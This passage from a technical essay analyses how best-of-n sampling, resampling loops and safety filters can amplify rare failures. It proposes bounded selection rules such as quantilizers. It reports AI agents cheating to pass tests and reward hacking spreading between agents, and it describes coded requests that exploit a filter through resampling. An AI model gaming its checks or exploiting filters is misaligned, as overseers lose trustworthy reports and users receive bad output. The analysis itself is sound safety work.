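Iyengar's formula for the second column is (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the probability that one run is correct and accepted, s is the probability that it is accepted, and N is the cap. The ratio a/s is the verifier's precision, and more tries cannot raise the success rate above it. At small N the verifier's errors have little effect. With 16 tries the agent solves the task almost as often as it would with perfect tests, so a trial run at that budget would suggest the tests are good enough.

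A certificate that the agent cheats in at most 0.5% of runs would be correct here, but the user receives a cheat in up to 33% of requests. That is 67 times the base rate, which is the density ratio 1/w for uncapped rejection sampling with w = 0.015. The tests reject about 99.5% of the runs that fail to solve the task, so they are not unusually weak. Cheats make up so much of the accepted output because honest solutions are rare. If the agent solved a harder task honestly in only 0.1% of runs, five sixths of the accepted outputs would be cheats.

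Current agents cheat often enough for this to matter. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the newest models, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The next table applies these rates to tasks of different difficulty, assuming that every cheat passes the tests and that agents cheat equally often on harder tasks.

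| Cheating rate per run | Cheats among accepted outputs, if 50% of runs succeed honestly | If 10% do | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 8.0% | 14% | 44% | 89% |
| 18.6% | 27% | 65% | 95% |

Even the lowest rate becomes a serious problem on tasks the agent rarely solves, which is where operators have most reason to resample. The rate may not be constant, and some of the 25 scenarios may have rates far above the average.

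Cheating also occurs in tests of hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute found it in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In one set of tests, five models had to find hidden strings inside simulated computer systems. All five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Such rates are hard to measure because people and language-model judges both miss cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by planting known loopholes in command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

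All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If later attempts can read earlier ones, that assumption fails and the nε bound no longer holds, because the later candidates don't follow the certified distribution. Vaid (2026) measured the effect in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could read any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. Keeping rejected attempts in an agent's context may therefore raise the failure rate of the next attempt.

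### When further tries do more harm than good

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested resampling on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original unit tests miss many bugs. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task, and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

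A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Several of these models could not match a single sample from GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

Iyengar found that a different rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, rises with the model's ability. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs, so these can make up a smaller share of the programs that pass even if each is more likely to pass.

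In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong but accepted program as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They subtracted nothing for computation. When the loss was above zero, the best number of tries was finite and often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero.

The best number of tries is finite because tasks differ. On a single task, the share of cheats among accepted outputs is the same on every try, so resampling is either always worthwhile or never worthwhile. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with an honest success rate of 50%, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1%, and that the agent cheats in 0.5% of runs on both. On the first try, 2% of accepted outputs are cheats. After 20 rejected tries, nearly all the tasks still open are hard ones, and 83% of the outputs accepted from then on are cheats. If accepting a cheat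 does as much harm as an honest solution does good, the system should have stopped by then.

Adding more verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that for a third of wrong answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500, at least six of eight language-model judges rated the answer correct. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), derive the same limit for scores with normally distributed, correlated errors. In that case, accuracy levels off as the number of scorers grows.

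Taking a majority vote over several judgements can even lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers 90% of the time, a third of wrong answers 75% of the time, and the remaining wrong answers 5% of the time. One judgement accepts 28% of wrong answers. A majority over many judgements accepts 33% of them, because it almost always accepts the wrong answers that usually fool a single judgement. It also accepts nearly all correct answers, but this is a smaller relative increase. If half of the candidates are correct, precision drops from 76% to 75%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it increases the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

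### Experiments with reward models

The standard experiment on reward models is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every value of n, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran best-of-n with a proxy model as the scorer and recorded the gold scores of the selected answers.

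The proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. Its gain over the base model followed

R = d·(α − β·d), with d = √KL,

where α and β depend on the proxy model. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a higher α and a lower β, so their gold scores climbed further before turning. A larger language model didn't make the decline start noticeably earlier.

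The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of n, the gold score declines slowly as n increases. If it peaked at 100 candidates, the gain would not vanish until about five million. The KL values came from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, so the law really relates the gold score to n.

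Scoring errors that are normally distributed and independent of quality cannot cause the downturn, because the selected output's true quality is then on average a fixed fraction of its score, and both keep rising with n. If the errors vary as much as quality does, the average gain in true quality is 1.25 standard deviations at n = 16 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

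In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the law using larger models: a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their new law explains 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the output distribution directly.

Both studies use a reward model as the ground truth. Math problems provide a more objective standard because each answer is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per problem and drew subsets from them to simulate best-of-n at different values of n. With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the estimated reward kept rising. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with n = 8,192.

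| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other two, so OASST's loss is clear only on GSM8K. Even with thousands of candidates, answers selected by the larger reward models still scored well above the base model's. The value of n at which selection starts to do harm depends on the scorer, so an operator cannot assume that the value from someone else's experiment will apply.

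These experiments measure average quality, which can improve even as the rare failures that a certificate is about become more common. In the example with two kinds of failure, the failure rate rises tenfold by n = 1,000, but this affects only one answer in a thousand and would hardly show in the average if other answers were still improving. Choosing n at the peak of the quality curve therefore does not protect a one-in-a-million guarantee.

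### Whether there is a single turning point

Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the value of n after which true quality declines. They state a theorem that, as n grows, average true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. If that were always so, an operator could find the best n by increasing it until quality started to drop.

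The theorem as stated is too broad, because it covers any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality. Suppose 99% of failures score at the 90th percentile and 1% at the very top. The amplification factor is then 1 for a single draw, 3.9 at n = 10, 0.72 at n = 60 and 10 at n = 1,000, so the failure rate rises, falls and rises again. The claim of a single turning point does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Typical reward models may well meet this condition on average, since higher scores mean better answers up to some point and worse ones beyond it. An operator usually has too few examples of a rare failure to check whether the condition holds for it.

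### How fast the loss can grow

Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-n contains both effects of a larger n. They write N for the number of candidates and ε² for the scorer's mean squared error on base-model outputs for a given prompt. (This ε is a scoring error, unlike the failure probability in earlier sections.) True quality lies between 0 and R. They compare best-of-N with any better distribution of answers one might hope to match, and let C be the average density ratio of that target distribution, taken over its own outputs. C is large if the base model rarely writes the good answers. Up to constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

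R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the N candidates is as good as the target's answers, and it shrinks as N grows. The second accounts for the scorer's errors on the selected answers and follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as the earlier bound on average loss.

For example, with constant factors omitted and R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.56 at N = 100 and reaches its minimum of 0.31 at about N = 440. At N = 10,000 it is 1.0, which is the whole quality scale, so it no longer guarantees anything. With the best N for each scorer, the bound on the shortfall is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), so making the scorer's error a thousand times smaller reduces the bound only about a hundredfold.

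A simple example shows how best-of-N can lose about √(N·ε²), as it does in Huang and colleagues' worst cases. Suppose the scorer is exactly right except on a share 1/N of outputs, which it overrates by ε·√N. Its mean squared error is then (1/N)·(N·ε²) = ε². A batch of N candidates contains at least one overrated output about 63% of the time. If the scorer ranks overrated outputs highest, the system loses about ε·√N whenever one appears. With ε = 0.01 and N = 2,500, the scorer overrates about one output in 2,500 by half the quality scale.

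The construction uses a different scorer for each N. With one fixed scorer, the loss never exceeds the scorer's largest error, however large N is. An operator who knows only ε has to allow for the worst case at the chosen N. Knowing where the errors lie would give a tighter limit on the loss.

For rare failures, the √N limit is often weaker than the nε bound. In the example with two kinds of failure, one output in a million is an overrated failure. If the scorer is wrong by 1 on each of these and right elsewhere, its mean squared error is one in a million. At N = 1,000, the limit √(N·ε²) is then 0.032, while the true rate is 0.001. The other limit on average losses, N times the scorer's average absolute error, is exactly 0.001.

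The first term shrinks much faster, to R·e^(−N/M), under the stronger assumption that the target makes no answer more than M times as likely as the base model does. On problems with right and wrong answers, M is 1 divided by the base model's success rate. For a model that solves half of its problems and a scorer with ε = 0.1, about five candidates balance the two terms, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues suggest this is one reason best-of-n was hard to beat in many of their mathematics experiments. They also prove that, in general, no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of √(C·ε²), however many candidates it draws, although some rules avoid the growth with N.

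### Heavy-tailed errors and small KL divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether keeping the KL divergence small protects against scorer errors. The score is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at). Extreme values are then much more common than under a normal distribution, though still rare.

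Their first theorem is that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some output distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. To construct it, they choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs contribute at least c to the average score, because each scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the negative logarithm of these outputs' total probability under the base model. For a heavy tail, this negative logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero as t increases.

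Suppose the base model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ for all t ≥ 1, so the average score is 1.5. With c = 10, two choices of the threshold give the following results.

| Threshold | Original probability above it | New probability | Density ratio | KL (nats) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10⁷ | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 10¹³ | 0.0003 | 16.5 |

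In the second row, 99,999 answers out of 100,000 are the same as before. If true quality is light-tailed, the one remaining answer cannot noticeably raise the average quality, so the high score reflects almost no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Best-of-n cannot produce either distribution with a small n. Its density ratio never exceeds n, so the first row would require at least ten million candidates, and the KL formula gives 15 nats for that many instead of 0.15. Best-of-16 on the same scores raises the average only from 1.5 to 3.4, at 1.84 nats. The argument applies fully to fine-tuned models, whose density ratio has no such limit.

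A second result by Kwa and colleagues is closer to best-of-n. It concerns a system that returns a random output from those scoring above t, as threshold rejection does and as best-of-n roughly does when n is large. Suppose the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Then, as t rises, the average true quality of the returned outputs approaches that of the base model, because a very high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from very high quality, and so no longer indicates quality. If instead the error's tail is light enough and true quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as t rises.

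So heavy tails can make best-of-n useless at large n, but with independent errors they do not make it worse than a single draw. For a certificate, this is the mild case, in which the amplification factor drifts back towards 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that transforming the reward to make its tail light can sometimes prevent the catastrophe in training. This doesn't help best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves the winner unchanged.

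Real reward models have so far looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normal. The evidence on Starling was less clear for uniformly random token sequences. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimisation method from research on adversarial attacks. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the base model and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Best-of-n would almost never sample such a sequence.

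Mroueh shows that if scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, best-of-n raises the average score itself by at most σ·√(2·(log n − (n − 1)/n)). At n = 16, this bound is 1.92σ, and the gain for normally distributed scores is 1.77σ.

Even with light-tailed errors, choosing the highest-scoring output can fail to keep improving true quality if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs, but makes normally distributed errors with zero mean on outputs whose quality is within one standard deviation of the mean. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated middling outputs, and true quality stops improving as n grows. They suspect that such dependence also explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed, independent errors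 would not cause one. The overrated failures at the start of this section are an extreme case, because the scorer's largest errors fall exactly on the outputs that must be rare under the certificate, and only the number of candidates limits how common those outputs become.

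## Choosing a selection rule that limits the shift

In best-of-n, the number of candidates determines how widely the system searches for a good answer. It is also the only limit on how much more common a failure can become, so an operator who wants a wider search has to accept a weaker certificate. Other selection rules set that limit separately, so a system can draw hundreds of candidates while no output becomes more than, say, ten times as likely as in a single draw from the model.

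### Quantilizers

A quantilizer returns a random output from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. With q = 0.1, it samples from the base model's best-scoring 10%, and outputs within that group keep their relative probabilities. Threshold rejection is a quantilizer if the threshold is set for each prompt so that a fraction q of the base model's samples pass.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the rule in 2015 for AI agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might crash the market if it always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer whose base distribution reflects what people usually do is more likely to choose an ordinary action.

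Every output in the top fraction has a density ratio of 1/q, and all others have a ratio of 0. As under best-of-n, no output's contribution to an average cost can grow by more than the largest ratio, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's for any cost that is never negative. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the examples of 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The bound holds even if the operator doesn't know what the cost is. If the cost is 1 for outputs in the failure set and 0 for the rest, the failure probability is at most ε/q.

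Taylor also proved that no rule with the same limit on the density ratio has a higher expected score. Let s(y) be the score of output y and t the score at the quantilizer's threshold. Let r(y) be the density ratio under some competing rule and r*(y) the ratio under the quantilizer. Both ratios average 1 over base-model outputs, so the competitor's expected score minus the quantilizer's equals the base-model average of

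(r(y) − r*(y)) · (s(y) − t).

Above the threshold, r* is at the limit, so the first factor is zero or negative and the second is positive. Below the threshold, r* is 0, so the first factor is zero or positive and the second is negative. The product of the two factors is therefore never positive for any output, so its average cannot be positive, and the competitor cannot do better than r*.

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same ceiling on the density ratio as best-of-n and a higher win rate, 0.969 instead of 0.941 at n = 16. An operator could instead set q = 2/(n + 1), which keeps best-of-n's win rate and lowers the ceiling to (n + 1)/2, or 8.5 instead of 16. This almost halves the limit on rare failures, though the KL divergence is slightly higher than best-of-n's, at 2.14 nats instead of 1.84.

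### Objections to the cost limit

The limit is relative to the base distribution, which must therefore itself be safe. MIRI lists this dependence among the weaknesses of quantilizers. For a language model, a certificate can establish that the base distribution is safe, but only on the prompts it covers. If an attacker finds a prompt on which the base model fails 20% of the time, a limit of ten times that rate is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

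The limit also doesn't help when harms are unbounded. Suppose one output in a billion does a billion units of harm. It adds one unit to the base model's expected harm, yet a test with a million draws will almost certainly miss it. If the worst harms are large enough relative to their probability, the expected harm is infinite, and so is any multiple of it. A certificate can still limit how often failures occur, but not their average severity.

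The proof also requires that harm never be negative, so the limit does not apply to net harm when hidden benefits offset hidden harms. Suppose half of a model's answers do 100 units of unmeasured good and half do 100 units of unmeasured harm, for an average effect of zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might select only harmful answers, for an average of −100. Expected harm only doubles, which is well within the tenfold limit, but no benefits remain to offset it.

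Even when the hidden cost is bounded, lowering q too far weakens the guarantee. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the base model's expected hidden cost is k on the same scale, the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q. With k = 0.005, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 0.90. Direct sampling (q = 1) and q = 0.01 both guarantee only 0.495.

Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a system makes two decisions and picks each at random from its top eighth. Both decisions fall in their top eighths once in 64 cases under the base distribution but always under the quantilizer, so the density ratio for the pair is 64. Ranking pairs of decisions and sampling from the top eighth of pairs would keep the ratio at 8. The same compounding of ratios weakens certificates under tree search and in conversations. If a chatbot selects each of ten replies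 with a limit of 10 on the density ratio, the limit for the whole conversation is 10¹⁰, which would make a certificate for whole conversations useless. If a certificate instead covers each reply after any conversation history, its bound on each reply would weaken only tenfold.

### Soft best-of-n

A quantilizer requires the score at which the top fraction begins for each prompt, whereas soft best-of-n uses only the scores of a single batch. The system draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the candidate's score and τ is a temperature. A very high τ amounts to direct sampling, and lower values favour high scores more strongly.

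As n grows with τ fixed, the selected distribution approaches the ideal result of reinforcement learning, in which each output's density ratio is proportional to e^(s/τ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the actual one is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/n. With 1,000 candidates, this bound is 0.013 nats at τ = 0.25 and 5.5 nats at τ = 0.1, so smaller values of τ need far more candidates for the same guarantee.

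The paper's exact formula for the output distribution also gives a limit on the density ratio. The ratio for an output y is the average, over the other n − 1 candidates, of n·e^(s(y)/τ) divided by the sum of all n candidates' weights. Each of the others has a weight of at least 1, so the ratio cannot exceed

n · e^(1/τ) / (e^(1/τ) + n − 1).

This limit is never above n or e^(1/τ). At τ = 0.5, it is 5.3 for 16 candidates and stays below 7.4 for any number of candidates. At τ = 0.1, e^(1/τ) is about 22,000, so n is again the only useful limit for batches of ordinary size.

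The large value at τ = 0.1 comes from a worst case in which nearly every other output scores close to zero. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest ratio at τ = 0.1 is only about 10, however many candidates the system draws. To use the lower figure in a certificate, an operator would have to establish the score distribution for every prompt.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study soft best-of-n with an imperfect scorer. They find, in theory and in experiments, that its random choice reduces the damage from scoring errors, especially when the scorer is poor. Their measure of scorer error is (1/b) times the logarithm of the average of e^(b·error²), which gives large errors more weight as b increases. At b near 0, it equals the mean squared error. If a scorer is wrong by 1 on one output in a million and right elsewhere, its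 mean squared error is 0.000001, but the weighted measure at b = 10 is about 0.002. The weighting makes rare, large errors easier to see, but a tester still has to draw some of the affected outputs to estimate the measure.

Wang and colleagues extend soft best-of-n by adding a multiple of the base model's log-probability to each score. A positive multiple favours likely outputs, much as a lower sampling temperature would. Reweighting candidates drawn at the certified settings keeps the ceiling of n, whereas changing the temperature voids the certificate. The tighter ceiling of e^(1/τ) no longer applies, because log-probabilities can vary far more than a score between 0 and 1.

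### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, whose density ratio grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. It multiplies each output's base probability by the weight

relu((s − λ)/β),

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. Outputs that score below the cutoff λ therefore disappear, and those above it gain weight in a straight line. The operator sets β, and a larger β keeps the system closer to the base model. The cutoff λ follows from β, since the weights must average 1 over base-model outputs. This distribution maximizes the expected score minus β times half the chi-squared divergence from the base model.

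The system samples from it in four steps:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the weights of these candidates average 1. Sorting the scores makes this a quick calculation.
3. Compute the largest possible weight, M = (R_max − λ)/β, where R_max is the highest score the scorer can give.
4. Draw new candidates one at a time, accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first accepted. After N rejections, return one further draw as it is.

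For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.684, so the system discards more than two thirds of outputs. An output that scores 0.8 becomes 2.3 times as likely, and one that scores 1 becomes 6.3 times as likely. For any other distribution of scores in that range, an output can become at most about R_max/β, or 20, times as likely, and drawing more candidates does not raise this limit. With the same β, the exponential weights of soft best-of-n could make an output e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely.

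A certificate for the actual program must also allow for errors in the estimated cutoff. If the first batch puts the cutoff too high, the system accepts fewer outputs and returns each of them more often than intended. The second batch contains at most N + 1 fresh draws, so a bad estimate that occurs with probability p adds at most p·(N + 1)·ε to the failure probability. With N = 3,000 and p = 0.001, that is about 3ε.

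This argument depends on the fresh second batch. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused one set of candidates for both steps, and in their main comparison they fell back on best-of-N when the system accepted nothing. Those shortcuts are reasonable in research, but an operator who copied them could prove only the general limit of Nε.

With N = 8,192 and the best value of β for each task, the rule avoided most of the harm from the weakest reward model, OASST. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 0.9% above the base model's, while best-of-N's was 5.6% below. With the stronger Llama-RM, the two rules performed about equally on all three benchmarks. Many of the differences in the full comparison were not statistically significant.

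### Choosing at random from the best candidates

Sriraman and Block penalize density ratios above a chosen limit M. The penalty is the amount by which each output's ratio exceeds M, averaged over the base model and multiplied by R_max. It is at least as large as any gain in score from exceeding the limit. The best distribution under this penalty is the base model restricted to its top-scoring 1/M of outputs, a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

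To approximate it, the system draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, it picks from the best 100. If N is no larger than M, only the best candidate is left to pick, so the rule is ordinary best-of-N.

The limit on the density ratio holds exactly for every N and doesn't require estimating the quantile. The proof extends the one for the nε bound. If the pool holds k candidates, a random pick returns any given failure with probability at most 1/k, so the bound falls from Nε to Nε/k. Since k is at least N/M, this is at most Mε. A batch of 1,600 candidates may contain a failure up to 1,600 times in a million, but the system will return that failure at most one time in a hundred.

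The same proof covers any rule that gives each candidate at most a 1/k chance of being selected, even if the scorer is adversarial. An operator could therefore get the same guarantee from soft best-of-n by capping each candidate's selection probability at 1/k.

The next table compares the rules on scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with each rule set so that its largest density ratio is 16. The last column gives the limit when only the range of the scores is known.

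| Rule | Setting | Average score | Limit for any distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 1/16 | 0.969 | 16 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 1/128 | 0.958 | about 128 |
| Best-of-n | n = 16 | 0.941 | 16 |
| Soft best-of-n, very large n | τ = 1/16 | 0.938 | 8.9 million |

The quantilizer has the highest average score, as Taylor proved it must, and needs no assumption about the scores. Whether it is safer than best-of-16 depends on how the failures score. If all failures score at the 90th percentile, this quantilizer never returns one, whereas best-of-16 makes them 3.3 times as common. If they all score at the 95th percentile, the quantilizer makes them 16 times as common and best-of-16 only 7.4 times.

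### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-n makes suboptimal use of an imperfect scorer. They measure a selection rule by the expected true quality of its outputs, and the scorer by its root-mean-square error η on base-model outputs. Even when best-of-n is well tuned, its shortfall in quality can be proportional to η^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. InferenceTimePessimism has a shortfall of about √C·η, where C is again the target's average density ratio. This matches, up to a constant factor, their lower bound on the shortfall of any rule.

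For the earlier example with C = 10, η = 0.01 and quality between 0 and 1, the bound falls from 0.31 for best-of-n to about 0.03, ignoring constants. This requires a β of about 0.003, which allows the density ratio to reach roughly 316. An operator who can tolerate only a tenfold increase in failures therefore cannot use that setting or get the better quality guarantee.

Sriraman and Block reply that these are often the wrong measures. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so there may be no true numerical quality for the scores to match. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which answer best-of-n returns.

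They therefore measure success by win rate, and the scorer by its pairwise error d. To compute d, draw two outputs from the base model and compare the scorer's ranking with the true one. Opposite rankings count as an error of 1, and a tie in only one of the two counts as 1/2. Up to constants, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of a target distribution's by at most

N·d·log(1/d) + E,

where E measures how much of the target distribution has a density ratio above N/log(1/d). They prove that, in general, no rule based on sampled and scored candidates can improve on a well-tuned N by more than a logarithmic factor. They also construct cases where the distribution behind InferenceTimePessimism loses more win rate than their own rule by any chosen factor.

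The two sets of theorems are compatible because either kind of error can be small while the other is large. A scorer that gives every answer ten times its true quality makes no pairwise errors but has a large squared error. Now suppose half of all answers are equally excellent and the rest are almost equally poor. Tiny random errors can scramble the order among the poor answers, so the pairwise error stays above 1/16 even as the squared error goes to zero. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in expected quality.

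According to both papers, a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyzes the choice between greedy and cautious rules in terms of the distribution of scores near the maximum, where a few extreme scores can largely determine which answer is selected.

For someone holding a certificate, the relevant true quality is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a failure. The squared-error assumption then adds little, because Huang and colleagues' penalty for scorer error, √N·η, often gives a much weaker bound on rare failures than the general limit Nε, which requires no assumption about the scorer.

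The pairwise assumption is even less useful here. Any two acceptable answers truly tie, so a scorer that ranks one above the other has an error of 1/2 on that pair. Almost every pair consists of two acceptable answers, so a scorer that never gives ties has a pairwise error of about 1/2, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Win rate is also a poor measure of rare harm. If the failure rate rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the win rate would drop by at most about 0.001, however severe the failures were.

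The density-ratio limit, not either optimality result, therefore carries a certificate over to the selected distribution. The operator can use the two theories to choose among rules that stay within the limit. Huang and colleagues' analysis is more relevant if answers differ widely in quality and the size of the difference matters, and Sriraman and Block's if the operator judges the system by which of two answers people prefer.

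### Choosing the number of candidates

Suppose the base model fails with probability at most ε on every covered prompt, and the operator can tolerate a failure rate of δ. For best-of-n, the requirement is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n can be at most

log(1 − δ)/log(1 − ε) ≈ δ/ε.

With ε at one in a million and δ at one in 100,000, the largest permissible n is 10. At ten requests a second, a failure rate of δ means about 3,150 failures a year. Best-of-16 would exceed the tolerated rate in the worst case. If δ/ε is below 2, the operator cannot use best-of-n without separate evidence about how the scorer ranks failures.

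N can exceed δ/ε if the selection rule limits the shift separately. The system draws N candidates and returns one at random from the k highest-scoring, where k is at least N·ε/δ. In this example, k must be at least a tenth of N. The win rates below equal 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)), assuming the scorer produces no ties.

| Candidates | Size of the pool | Limit on failures per million | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
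| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.941 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.929 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 0.941 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.946 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.950 |

With 50 candidates and a pool of five, the system matches the win rate of best-of-16 and stays within the tolerated failure rate, but uses about three times as much computation. Adding many more candidates helps little, since the win rate can never exceed 0.95 at this limit. N should be a multiple of δ/ε, because rounding up the pool size leaves part of the tolerated failure rate unused. With 15 candidates, for instance, the pool must hold two, and the win rate is 0.906, slightly lower than with ten candidates.

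The separate limit protects only against failures in the returned answer. If scoring runs candidate programs, as in the earlier example of code that deletes files, the number of programs run must be at most δ/ε, regardless of the pool's size.

Users can add their own selection by asking for new answers and keeping the one they like best. If the service allows five answers per request, the density ratio of the answer a user keeps can be up to five times the system's own limit. To stay within a total of ten, the operator would have to set M to 2 and choose each answer at random from the better half of its candidates.

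## Safety filters and resampling loops with their own certificates

Operators also use selection to make answers safer. A filter checks each candidate, and the system draws another if the filter rejects it. The general limits on selection apply to this loop even if the filter is useless, but operators usually hope to claim a lower failure rate than the base model's.

### When a filter lowers the failure rate

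Suppose the base model fails with probability ε on a prompt. The filter accepts a share w of all candidates and a share m of the failures, which is its miss rate. Without a cap on tries, every accepted candidate becomes 1/w times as likely, so the failure probability after filtering is

ε · m/w.

Filtering helps if the filter accepts failures less often than it accepts candidates overall, and hurts if it accepts them more often.

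For an ordinary question, a filter might accept 98% of candidates and miss 5% of failures. Resampling until a candidate passes then cuts the failure rate about twentyfold. Suppose an attacker instead asks for dangerous instructions written in a code. The model nearly always refuses, but its refusals name the dangerous topic, so the filter rejects most of them and accepts only 1% of candidates. It also misses 20% of the coded instructions. Resampling then makes failures 20 times as common. The table gives failures per million requests for a base model that fails once in a million draws on either prompt.

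| Cap on tries | Ordinary question | Coded request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 12.7 |
| None | 0.05 | 20 |

With a single try, the system refuses whenever the filter rejects, and the failure rate per request is ε·m, which is at most ε. On the coded request, resampling raises the failure rate, and from the sixth try on this increase outweighs the filter's benefit. An operator who measures w and m on ordinary traffic would not notice this, because the attacker chooses the prompt. Without evidence about both rates on every prompt, the operator can claim only that T tries multiply the failure rate by at most T.

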